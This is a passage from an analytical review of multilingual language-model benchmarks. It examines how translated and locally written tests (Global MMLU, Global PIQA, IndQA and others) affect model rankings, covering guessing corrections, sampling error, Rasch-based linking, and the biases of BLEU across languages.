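The quality of machine translation also varies within one benchmark suite. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) examines five English tests that an earlier project translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. An automatic quality estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.87 for German, Danish and Swedish but 0.75 for Latvian. The estimate comes from a neural network that may be stricter in some languages than in others. The translated tests also had faults that can be checked without an estimate. In HellaSwag, a test of picking the best continuation of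 a text, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. In another test, the worked examples in the prompt mixed easy and hard questions in every language except English, which could affect any comparison with English scores.

### Do model rankings survive a change of questions?

MultiLoKo is a fairly weak test of whether local questions change the ranking of models. It ranks models by their average score over many languages, and positive and negative locality effects mostly cancel in that average. The averages run from 2.5 to 34, so many models are too far apart to swap places. Both sets of questions also ask for short facts from Wikipedia. Local questions could matter more to someone comparing similar models in a single language.

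Singh and colleagues found that model rankings changed more in Global MMLU. Annotators examined 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and marked those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The researchers called these 792 questions *culturally sensitive* and the other 2,058 *culturally agnostic*. They then ranked 14 models on each group and compared each ranking with the one on all 2,850 questions. On average, there were 5.7 rank changes per language on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones.

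Of the culturally sensitive questions tagged with a culture, 86.5 per cent concern Western culture, and 64.5 per cent of those tagged with a region concern North America. The Hindi version therefore mostly tests what a model knows about the West, so the changes in rank cannot show how the models would rank on questions written in India.

The comparison between 5.7 and 3.4 is also uneven. The agnostic questions make up 72 per cent of the full set, so a ranking based on them will tend to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive questions are fewer, which leaves more room for chance. They also cover different subjects:

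| | Culturally sensitive | Culturally agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.9% | 45.0% |

A model that is strong in history and weak in mathematics would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if culture made no difference. The mix of subjects probably also explains why large open models averaged 66.8 on the sensitive questions and only 61.6 on the agnostic ones, although the sensitive questions require extra knowledge. In a smaller version of the benchmark, with 200 questions of each kind per language, scores were lower on the sensitive questions. Using equal numbers of questions cannot by itself cause this reversal, because each kind is averaged separately, so it must come from which questions, languages or models the smaller comparison included.

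*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test that combines text and images, includes questions about specifically Korean matters, many of which concern law and business. After adjustment for subject, the model Qwen3-VL-235B still scored 13 points lower on these than on the other questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 19 points. The subject mix therefore does not account for the whole deficit, though the Korean-specific questions could still be harder in other ways.

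A more direct test of model rankings comes from Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*. They ran 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Within the translated MMLU, the culturally sensitive and agnostic questions ranked the models almost identically, with tau between 0.91 and 0.94. Agreement with the local tests varied much more:

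| Local test | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish university entrance and professional exams) | 0.89 | 95% |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs) | 0.85 | 93% |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 91% |
| SwedishFacts (people and events in Sweden) | 0.51 | 76% |

Even high agreement between translated and local scores may mean only that large models do well on every test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and its reading score in the language. Adding the translated score explained 13 percentage points more of the variation in Skolprov scores, but it did not significantly improve predictions for SwedishFacts.

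SwedishFacts is the test most similar to MultiLoKo's local questions, but it is the only one of these tests without answer options. Its low agreement with MMLU could come from the Swedish content, the format, or both. In MultiLoKo, both sets of questions are open-ended and rank the models similarly, which is one reason to suspect the format. However, MultiLoKo's ranking is also steadier because it averages over many languages, so the two results are not directly comparable.

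Two tests can agree with each other and still be poor guides to what users prefer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared benchmark rankings of 30 models with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two models' answers and vote for the better one. They found these correlations for Chinese:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Correlation with votes |
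|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| MMLU | Machine translation from English | 0.47 |
| Global MMLU | Translation from English with human input | 0.49 |
| ARC (science questions) | Machine translation from English | 0.82 |
| MGSM (arithmetic) | Translation from English | 0.86 |

Wu and colleagues cite CMMLU's advantage over the two versions of MMLU as evidence that localised benchmarks are crucial. Because the three tests have a similar format, the result does suggest that the source of the questions can change how models rank. But CMMLU is the only localised test in the comparison, and it covers one language. With 30 models, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.68 is roughly 0.43 to 0.84, which overlaps widely with the interval around 0.47.

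The two translated tests of science and arithmetic agreed with the votes better than CMMLU did, so a test's subject can matter more than whether its questions are local. The votes are also an imperfect standard for local knowledge. Wu and colleagues found, in a sample of requests from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, that writing tasks were the most common kind in all six languages they examined. A test of Chinese history could measure its subject well and still agree poorly with votes on such requests.

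### Does a raw comparison hide a benefit of the local language?

In most of MultiLoKo's languages, models answer local questions better in the original language than in English translation, a difference called the mother tongue effect, although they are generally stronger in English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports the same effect for GPT and Gemini models in every language tested. Facts a model has learned in one language do not always seem to be available in another. Of the MultiLoKo questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in the original language or in English, it answered only 46 per cent correctly in both.

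Asking a question in the local language makes it harder to understand if the model's command of that language is weak, but it may also help the model recall facts it learned in that language. The mother tongue effect is the net result of these two effects, so a value of zero could mean that neither exists or that they cancel out.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with 79 models and 13 languages other than English. They used culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU to estimate how much a model loses by working in the local language. For local knowledge, they took multiple-choice questions from regional benchmarks, kept those that native speakers judged culture-specific, and translated them into English. They fitted the Rasch model, so the differences are in log-odds and do not depend on how hard each set of questions is. Their *knowledge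 gap* is

(local − English, on culture-specific questions) − (local − English, on culture-agnostic questions)

In the letters of the MultiLoKo table, this corresponds to (A − B) − (C − D). The averages for some of the languages were:

| | Culture-specific questions | Culture-agnostic questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.48 | −0.44 | +0.92 |
| French | +0.42 | −0.37 | +0.79 |
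| Telugu and Nepali | −0.27 | −1.22 | +0.95 |

In Telugu and Nepali, the models did worse in the local language on both kinds of question, so a raw comparison would favour English, but the loss was much smaller on culture-specific questions. If a model has an even chance of answering a question in English, the change of −0.27 in log-odds for culture-specific questions lowers that chance to 43 per cent, while the change of −1.22 for the other questions lowers it to 23 per cent. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference as better access to local knowledge in the local language, hidden by the models' weak command of that language. The knowledge gap was positive in 98 per cent of the model-language combinations they reported. For the strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the benefit was usually visible in the raw comparison because their performance drops less outside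 English.

This method assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged, which Dhar, Peng and Søgaard's results for MMLU make doubtful. The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into the local language, and the culture-specific questions from the local language into English. If translation makes a question harder, it lowers the local score on the first set and the English score on the second, and both errors increase the knowledge gap. A loss of 0.3 in each direction would add 0.6 to the gap without any difference in access to knowledge. Models that had seen the original questions in training would produce the same pattern. Native speakers checked the English translations and removed poor ones, which should have reduced the error from translating into English.

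Translation can't easily explain the differences between models, because they all answered the same translated questions. Six models built in China had an average knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the others. Their training seems to have made Chinese more useful for questions about China, though it may have included the exam questions themselves. Raw scores therefore probably hide some benefit of the local language, but its size is uncertain. Researchers could get a better estimate by translating the original questions into another language and back, so that models answer translated text in both languages.

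## Commonsense tests written in each language: Global PIQA and IndQA

MultiLoKo tests facts that a model may never have read. A test of common sense should depend less on gaps in a model's reading, because its items concern everyday matters that most people in a community know. Global PIQA tests common sense in 141 language varieties, with one half written locally and the other translated from English. Its organisers hope that comparing the two halves will show whether a model's weakness in a language comes from its general reasoning or from its grasp of the local culture. This comparison works only if scores on the two halves, and on the local sets of different languages, are comparable.

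### Two halves written under different rules

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to Global PIQA. The local half has 100 items in each of 136 varieties. Each item gives a situation or question and two solutions, one correct. The writers had to choose things an average native speaker would know, and the organisers encouraged them to draw on local food, customs and folklore. For the parallel half, two native English speakers wrote questions with four options and as few cultural references as possible. Gemini models translated these into 131 varieties and native speakers corrected the translations, which left 103 questions.

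The organisers ran 146 models and listed the best score in each variety. Most of these scores are above 90 per cent on both halves, but a few languages show large differences:

| | Parallel half | Local half |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92 | 72 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 |

The organisers interpret the drops for Lingala and Plateau Malagasy as a sign that models know these languages better than their speakers' cultures. They also note that the local half varies substantially in difficulty between languages. This weakens their interpretation, because an unusually hard set of Lingala items would produce the same drop.

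Isoko, a language of southern Nigeria, shows the opposite pattern. A model that could not read Isoko would get about half the local items right. The best score on these items is 96, so at least one model understood them, unless the wrong options were easy to spot without understanding the text. The low parallel score must therefore be partly due to harder questions or to their translation.

The local sets were likely to be uneven because the organisers had far more material in some languages than in others. Hindi and Yoruba each had about 1,400 items, while many language varieties had little more than the required 100. The organisers picked culture-specific items first, so these fill the Hindi and Yoruba sets but make up only 13 per cent of the English set and 3 per cent of the Canadian French one. They also tried to remove questions about obscure history, but kept some where items were scarce.

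Cultural content does not explain every low score. Only 6 per cent of the Sundanese items in Global PIQA are culture-specific, yet the best score on the set is 70. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.6 on the everyday Sundanese translation of COPAL-ID, so models can read the language fairly well. Some of the Global PIQA items may therefore be unusually hard or have doubtful answers. Manipuri, a language of north-east India, has two local sets in different scripts. The best score is 91 on the set in Bengali script, where 17 per cent of the items are culture-specific, and 64 on the set in Meitei script, where all of them are. Since both sets are in the same language, the 27-point gap must come from the items, the script or both.

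Human scores help to show how hard each set is, but they exist for only 12 varieties, mostly from one person each. They range from 91 to 100 per cent. On the Mandarin set in simplified characters, the best model scored 94 and the human score was 95. On the Croatian set, both were 100. Models were about level with people in both languages, so the lower model score in Mandarin may not mean that models are weaker in it.

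### Correcting for guessing

A model that guesses will get about 25 per cent on the parallel half and 50 per cent on the local half. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. As with COPAL-ID, the result is the share of items the model knew, provided that it guesses evenly on the rest. For Lingala, the parallel score becomes (0.92 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.89 and the local score becomes (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.44. The other languages change as follows:

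| | Parallel, corrected | Local, corrected | Local minus parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 0.89 | 0.44 | −0.45 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 0.93 | 0.52 | −0.41 |
| Isoko | 0.47 | 0.92 | +0.45 |
| Urhobo | 0.55 | 0.78 | +0.23 |
| Idoma | 0.16 | 0.50 | +0.34 |

The difference between the halves was 20 points for Lingala and 36 for Isoko before the correction, and equal for the two languages after it. The raw scores understated Lingala's drop because guessing gives about 50 on a test with two options, so scores can't fall much lower.

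The correction does not adjust for difficulty, and it assumes that models guess evenly among the options, which they do not always do. A model that can rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the others will score 50 per cent, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. A model can also score below chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 20 per cent of the parallel questions right in Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, which gives a corrected score of −0.07. A model can't know a negative share of the answers, so this score reflects either bad luck or a tendency to pick certain wrong options.

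### What a hundred items can show

If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, its score on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The difference between two languages' scores then has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), about 4.2 points, so the 95 per cent margin is about 8 points either way. This applies to the local half, where the two languages' items are unrelated. The margin is usually smaller on the parallel half because an item that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the other.

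Chance can therefore account for much of the spread between languages. If the true accuracy were 95 per cent in all 136 varieties of the local half, scores would still typically range from about 89 to about 100. All but ten of the best scores are in that range, so the order of languages within it means little. For example, a score of 100 in Slovak and 96 in English is not good evidence that models have better common sense in Slovak.

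Lingala's 20-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the organisers singled out Lingala and Plateau Malagasy because their drops were the largest among roughly 126 varieties with both halves, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstate the true ones. Correcting for guessing also magnifies the error. On the local half, the correction doubles every deviation from 50 per cent, so Lingala's corrected score of 0.44 has a margin of error of 0.18. Each language would need about 770 items to reduce the margin of error on a difference between two local scores near 90 per cent to 3 points.

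### Questions that break in translation

Using the same questions in every language avoids some of these problems, but some questions don't translate well into every language. One of the parallel questions depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar. At least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both, so the organisers dropped the question from every language. Ekpeye has no terms for north, south, east and west, so they dropped two questions about directions from the Ekpeye set only, leaving 101. According to the Urhobo contributor, Urhobo has only three colour words, for red, white and black. The translation of one question therefore uses adapted loan words for blue and yellow, which may make it harder than the English version.

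Translation can also erase the difference between the options in tests of social bias. Kumar used items with two continuations, such as a pair about a nurse that differ only in "she" or "he". Swahili pronouns do not mark gender, and Spanish often leaves the pronoun out. Kumar had to remove 14 Swahili and 13 Spanish translations because the two continuations had become identical.

If a translated question is faulty in one language, removing it only from that language leaves the tests slightly different. Removing it from every language keeps them parallel but narrows what they measure. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated well-known English tests into 61 languages and used GPT-4o to check each translation for changes in meaning, unnatural wording and conflicts with the local culture. A question that failed in one language was removed from all 61. ARC-Easy, a set of school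 science questions, lost only 17 of its 2,426 questions, while TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, lost 229 of 817. The remaining TruthfulQA questions may be fairer to compare across languages, but they cover fewer of the beliefs that vary between cultures.

Native speakers who corrected Global PIQA's translations changed an average of 25 characters per question across all varieties, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. These three languages are among the four with the lowest parallel scores. Gemini models had produced the translations, so the low scores in these languages probably owe a good deal to models' weak command of them, even if some questions also became harder.

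### IndQA and questions that models failed

OpenAI released IndQA in November 2025 to test reasoning about Indian culture and everyday life. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A group of 261 experts, including journalists and linguists, wrote the questions in ten fields, such as food, law and literature. For each question, they also provided an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of grading criteria.

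IndQA answers are free text, so a model gains almost nothing by guessing. Experts write the grading criteria for each question, and each criterion is worth points according to its importance. If a question has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 7 out of 10. Another model checks which criteria the answer meets. Even with perfect grading, scores would be hard to compare across languages, because experts in one language may have written stricter criteria than experts in another.

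OpenAI warns that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard" because the questions differ between languages. Comparisons also call for caution because OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and in some cases GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of them failed. This makes the test hard enough to measure progress, but a model can fail a question because it is hard or because the model is weak in the language.

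Suppose experts write 100 easy and 100 hard questions in Hindi, and the same numbers at the same difficulty in Odia. The models used for filtering know Odia less well, so they fail more of the easy Odia questions:

| | Hindi | Odia |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions kept | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Hard questions kept | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Share of kept questions that are easy | 11% | 36% |

A new model that is equally good in both languages, answering 90 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones correctly, would score 65 per cent on the full set in either language. On the kept questions, it would score 46 per cent in Hindi, or (9 + 32) / 90, and 58 per cent in Odia, or (45 + 36) / 140. The Odia score is higher because easy questions make up more of the kept set in Odia, the language the older models knew less well.

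It can even make a real weakness look like a strength. If the new model correctly answers only 80 per cent of easy and 30 per cent of hard questions in Odia, it would score 55 on the full Odia set, 10 points below Hindi. On the kept questions, it would score 48, 2 points above Hindi. The example assumes that the kept questions are no harder for the new model than the removed ones of the same type. In practice, models often fail on the same questions, which would lower the scores on the kept questions in both languages.

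IndQA's English translations can help test for this effect. If the filter kept many Odia questions only because the older models processed Odia text poorly, a model strong in English should do unusually well on the English versions of those questions. The test is imperfect because models may also be less accurate on facts about Odisha than on facts about Hindi-speaking regions.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track improvement within a model family, which avoids comparing languages. Comparisons between its models and those of other companies are less reliable, because the filter selected questions that OpenAI's models answered poorly, as the company acknowledges. The same problem affects comparisons with the older OpenAI models used for filtering. A later model with the same overall ability as GPT-4o but different weaknesses would score higher, because GPT-4o's weaknesses helped determine which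 questions were kept. Comparing two later models, neither of which was used in the filtering, largely avoids this problem.

Other test makers also favour difficult items but limit the comparisons they make. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses the hardest available grammar items in each language, so its grammar scores are for comparing models within a language. Its translation scores come from items shared by all languages. Some of Global PIQA's parallel questions also came from items that leading models had failed, but every language received the same questions.

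### How exam boards link two tests

Exam boards have a similar problem when they write a new version of a test. Scores may rise because this year's pupils are more able than last year's or because the questions are easier. The boards can separate these two effects by including some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both versions.

Suppose one group takes version A and gets 73 per cent of the anchors right, while another takes version B and gets 50 per cent right. In log-odds these scores are 1 and 0, so under the Rasch model the first group's ability is higher by 1. On the remaining questions, which differ between the versions, both groups score 62 per cent, or 0.5 in log-odds. The second group is less able but did just as well, so version B's remaining questions must be easier by 1. On those questions, the first group would have scored 82 per cent, or 1.5 in log-odds.

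This works only if the anchors are equally hard for both groups, so test developers run the usual check for biased items on the anchors and drop any that fail.

Between languages, the anchors have to be translations, and translating a question can change its difficulty. Dhar and colleagues review research on aptitude tests that has traced such changes to harder wording, differences in format and unfamiliar cultural content. Makers of multilingual benchmarks have sometimes assumed that careful translation prevents these changes. For *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people translate 900 reading questions into more than 100 languages, and told them to follow the wording of the passages closely so that the questions would stay equally difficult. The researchers concluded that the test poses "an equivalent challenge in all languages", which would mean that every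 question could be an anchor.

Dhar and colleagues' results for other translated tests make this doubtful, especially for languages that differ greatly from English. In Swahili, 63 per cent of the tested arithmetic questions and 69 per cent of the MMLU questions changed significantly in difficulty relative to English, well above the averages across all the languages. The difficulty rankings of the arithmetic questions had a correlation of 0.67 between English and Spanish, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Good anchors are therefore hardest to find for the languages where a fair comparison would be most useful. In MMLU, the difficulty order of science and medical questions changed less across languages than that of questions in other subjects, so anchors might have to come mostly from those fields.

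### What each method assumes to be equal

Researchers already use related methods to put different English tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capabilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, to compare models that took different tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides large English tests into parts and estimates the difficulty of the questions in each part separately. Because every model answered every question, it can then link the parts by choosing an offset and a slope for each one, so that the models' abilities have the same average and spread in every part.

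Using the models as the link makes sense when all the questions are in English and test the same skill. Between languages, it would remove the difference being measured. If a group of models has an average ability of 1 in English and 0 in Swahili, this method would add 1 to every Swahili ability and make the Swahili questions appear harder by 1. It could still show that one model loses more ability in Swahili than the others do, but not that models in general are weaker in Swahili.

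Zhang and colleagues made the opposite assumption in their study of local knowledge. They gave each question the same difficulty in both languages and let each model's ability differ between them. From the same data, they would conclude that the models were weaker in Swahili by 1.

| | Assumed to be equal | Allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (between parts of an English test) | The average and spread of the models' abilities | The difficulty of the questions |
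| Zhang and colleagues | The difficulty of a question and its translation | Each model's ability in each language |
| Dhar and colleagues | The overall difficulty of the anchors | Abilities, and the difficulty of other questions |

Collecting more answers from models cannot show which assumption is right, because the Rasch formula cannot separate ability from difficulty. Dhar and colleagues make the weakest assumption of the three, but they have to use the models' answers to choose the anchors, and a shift in difficulty shared by all the anchors would still be mistaken for a difference in ability.

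### Does a translated item still measure the same thing?

Linking also assumes that the two tests measure the same thing. Kumar examined this for social stereotypes by running ten open models on 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages. A score of 0.5 means that a model assigns equal likelihood to the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations, and a higher score means that it assigns more to the stereotyped one.

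The average English score was 0.536. All ten models had lower averages in all seven other languages, with drops ranging from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. Rewording the English items typically changed a model's average by only 0.008, and the drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording would explain. An auditor who looked only at the averages might conclude that the models were less biased in those languages.

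The scores of individual items do not support that conclusion. Scores on English items correlated at 0.48 with scores on the same items reworded in English, but at only 0.23 with scores on their Hindi translations. The correlation with translations rose only to 0.27 when Kumar kept just those that another model had judged fully faithful. Unreliable Hindi scores do not seem to explain the low correlation, because scores on Hindi items correlated at 0.84 with scores on their Hindi rewordings, although these rewordings changed the text less than translation does.

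The models also had preferences of similar strength in most languages. Their scores were on average 0.12 away from neutral in English and 0.11 to 0.16 away in the others, except Hindi, where longer sentences made the measure smaller. The lower averages therefore come largely from opposing preferences that cancel out. The models may have learned different associations in each language, or translation may have changed what the items express. In either case, such items would make poor anchors, because a model's answer to one version does little to predict its answer to the other.

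### What a link between the local sets would need

Global PIQA's parallel questions accompany the local ones in most varieties, but they would be unreliable anchors. In log-odds, the corrected scores for Lingala are 2.1 on the parallel questions and −0.2 on the local items, while those for Isoko are −0.1 and 2.4. If the parallel questions are equally hard in both languages, the local items are 2.4 harder than the parallel questions in Lingala and 2.6 easier in Isoko. The two local sets would then differ in difficulty by about 5, so a model with an even chance of answering a Lingala item correctly without guessing would do so for 99 per cent of the Isoko items.

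Part of that difference may be real, but the calculation counts everything a model doesn't know about life in the Congo as item difficulty. It would therefore hide the lack of local knowledge that the Lingala items were meant to reveal. In ordinary exams, the anchors cover the same content as the rest of the test. Culture-specific items cannot be anchors in this sense, because a question about Congolese customs tests something different when people in Nigeria answer it.

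To link local sets, researchers would have to use human scores instead. They could give each set to people who grew up with its language and culture, match the groups for age and education, and assume that each group knows its own culture's common sense equally well. Differences between the groups' scores would then estimate differences in the sets' difficulty. Human scores already exist for 12 varieties, but nearly all are above 90 per cent, which makes it hard to tell which set is harder. The sets would therefore also need some items that many local people get wrong.

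The parallel questions are easier to check. For instance, researchers in Kinshasa could randomly assign people who speak both Lingala and French to one version or the other. The two groups would have the same ability on average, so the difference in their scores on a question would measure how much its difficulty differs between the versions, without relying on any model. Participants would need to be about equally comfortable in both languages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent on one question, researchers would need about 200 people per version. The same 400 people could answer all the anchors, but each further pair of languages would require a new group of bilingual speakers.

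## Translation scored by shared words: BLEU into and out of English

Even when the items are the same in every language, an overlap metric may give different scores to equally good translations. BLEU is the most widely used of these metrics. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Vacillating Human Correlation of SacreBLEU in Unprotected Languages*, cite a survey of a decade of machine translation papers, almost 99 per cent of which relied on BLEU.

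### What BLEU counts

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. "The press is free", for example, has four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference.

If BLEU counted every match, a system could score well by repeating common words. For example, if the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the the the", every word of the output appears in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that each n-gram is credited at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so p₁ is 2/3.

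A system could also output only the few words it is sure of. To discourage this, BLEU has a brevity penalty, where c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference:

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

An output 10 per cent shorter than the reference has a penalty of exp(1 − 1/0.9), or 0.89, so it loses about a tenth of its score. The full formula is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

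The last factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. It is zero if any of them is zero, which happens often in single sentences, so researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. The documentation of SacreBLEU, the standard program for calculating the score, gives an English–German example with precisions of 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 per cent for runs of one to four words. With no brevity penalty, the score is 20.8, far below the single-word precision because longer runs match less often.

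### Languages with fewer, longer words

The English phrase "in our houses" is a single word in Turkish, *evlerimizde*, made up of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-de* (in). "In your houses" is *evlerinizde*, which differs by one letter. If a system makes the same mistake in both languages, writing "your" instead of "our", two of the three English words still match the reference, but the only Turkish word does not.

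The difference grows when the phrase is part of a sentence, because one wrong word breaks every run that contains it. Suppose the reference is "The children are waiting in our houses." or, in Turkish, *Çocuklar evlerimizde bekliyor.* With the full stop counted as a word, the same mistake has these effects:

| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Matching 2-grams | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
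| Matching 3-grams | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Matching 4-grams | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| BLEU for this sentence | 59.5 | 0 |

A whole Turkish test set would not score zero, since other sentences would contribute some longer matches.

A simple model gives an idea of the general size of the effect. Suppose a system gets each unit of meaning right 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. If every word expresses one unit, a run of n words matches with probability 0.9ⁿ. The geometric mean of 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³ and 0.9⁴ is 0.9^2.5, so BLEU is about 77. If every word packs in two units, both have to be right for the word to match, and BLEU falls to 0.9⁵, or 59. For other levels of accuracy, the scores are:

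| Units of meaning right | One unit per word | Two units per word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| 90% | 77 | 59 | 18 |
| 80% | 57 | 33 | 24 |
| 70% | 41 | 17 | 24 |

Real errors tend to cluster, so the true differences are probably smaller. The table also shows that a fixed correction would not work, because how much each score rises depends on how good the system already is. An improvement from 70 to 80 per cent raises both scores by about 16 points, while an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent raises one by 11 and the other by 18.

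In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) counted the words in 72,234 sentences from the European Parliament, each available in 21 languages. The English version has 2.09 million words and the Finnish version has 1.49 million, though both have between 11.5 and 11.7 million characters. On average, a Finnish word therefore carries about 1.4 times as much content as an English one.

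### Where one word ends and the next begins

Before BLEU can count words, a program has to split the text into tokens. This step, tokenisation, determines whether "houses." is one token or two, and whether "rich-text" is one, two, or three, counting the hyphen. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of a single online translation system in twelve directions, six out of English and six into it, using several common settings. Changing the settings moved the score by about one point on average and by up to 1.8 (from 31.2 to 33.0 for German into English), which is more than many published improvements.

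Scoring settings do not affect all languages in the same way. When Post switched from a popular tokeniser to the one in the official scoring script, the score for translation into Czech fell from 20.7 to 20.1, while the score for Turkish rose from 18.5 to 19.9. The gap between the two languages shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2, although the translations were unchanged.

Post also simulated the easy mistake of replacing rare words in both the output and the reference with the same placeholder, which makes any rare word match any other. This raised the Czech score by only 0.2 points but the Finnish score by 3.2, probably because more of the Finnish words were rare in the training data.

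Post wrote SacreBLEU to end this confusion. The program fetches the references itself, applies its own tokenisation and prints a line recording the settings, so researchers can compare scores from different papers. But its default tokenisation does not suit every language, because it depends on spaces and punctuation, and Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, a set of Japanese translations scores 2.1 with the default rules and 14.5 with MeCab, a program that separates Japanese words and endings. For Chinese, SacreBLEU treats each character as a token.

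These rules make the scores more sensible within each language, but they also mean that BLEU counts runs of characters in Chinese, runs of words and endings in Japanese, and runs of whole words in German. Kim and Kim tested how much the unit matters in Korean by scoring the output of four commercial systems with tokens of several sizes. The first system got 28.1 when the tokens were words, 38.3 when a version of MeCab separated the endings, and 48.7 when the tokens were characters. They also adjusted the length of the n-grams to each unit, using single words but pairs of characters. Pairs are harder to match than single tokens, so this adjustment must have made the differences between the scores smaller.

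A variant called spBLEU splits text in every language into word pieces from one shared vocabulary. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that its scores still differed across nine target languages when the translations had the same number of artificially inserted errors.

### One reference among many valid translations

BLEU gives no credit for a correct word that the human translator did not choose. Lerner and Yvon's collection includes a sentence from a German speech, translated into English as "In Europe, we have freedom of the press." The French version is *En Europe la presse est libre*, "in Europe the press is free". If a system translated the English sentence literally, as *En Europe, nous avons la liberté de la presse*, 5 of its 11 words (counting punctuation) would match the French version, as would 2 of its 10 word pairs, but none of its longer sequences. The Greek version follows the English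 word for word, so an equally literal Greek translation could score 100.

The standard and colloquial Indonesian versions of COPAL-ID are a more extreme case. Wibowo and colleagues had a second person check that the colloquial wording was natural and kept the meaning, yet BLEU between the two versions is only 3.98. A system that translated into flawless colloquial Indonesian would therefore score about 4 against the standard version. A user who wanted formal text could fairly object to the style, but a score that low normally suggests useless output.

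A second reference reduces the problem, because an n-gram then earns credit if it occurs in either. Post scored one system's English–Finnish output at 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two. Scores from test sets with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable. For years, the standard Arabic–English and Chinese–English test sets had four references each and produced scores in the high 40s. Post argues that these scores gave people an exaggerated idea of how well systems translated those languages.

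Giving every language the same number of references would not fully solve this. Some languages allow more freedom in word order than others, and some translators stay closer to the source. The more ways there are to word a sentence correctly, the less likely a good translation is to match the reference.

### The same speeches in 21 languages

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, tried to find out whether low BLEU scores out of English reflect harder translation or only the metric. They used parallel text from a later version of the collection of parliamentary proceedings that Koehn introduced in *Europarl* (2005). They kept only the sentences available in all 21 languages, about 190,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, so that no language had more training data or easier topics. They trained 40 systems from scratch with the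 same design and settings, one into English and one out of it for each of the other 20 languages.

BLEU was higher into English than out of English for every language except French, averaging 43.5 into English and 38.7 out of it. Earlier researchers had taken such gaps as evidence that it is harder to translate into languages with rich word endings. Bugliarello and colleagues reject that inference, arguing that BLEU can compare systems only when the test set, the target language and the tokenisation are all the same. English uses five words for "I will have been programming" where another language might use one, so a translation into English has more chances of a partial match.

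### Bits saved by the source sentence

Their alternative, *cross-mutual information*, measures how much easier it is to predict a translation after reading the source. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences. A sentence with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a sentence with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a less predictable one costs more. The definition is

XMI(S → T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S)

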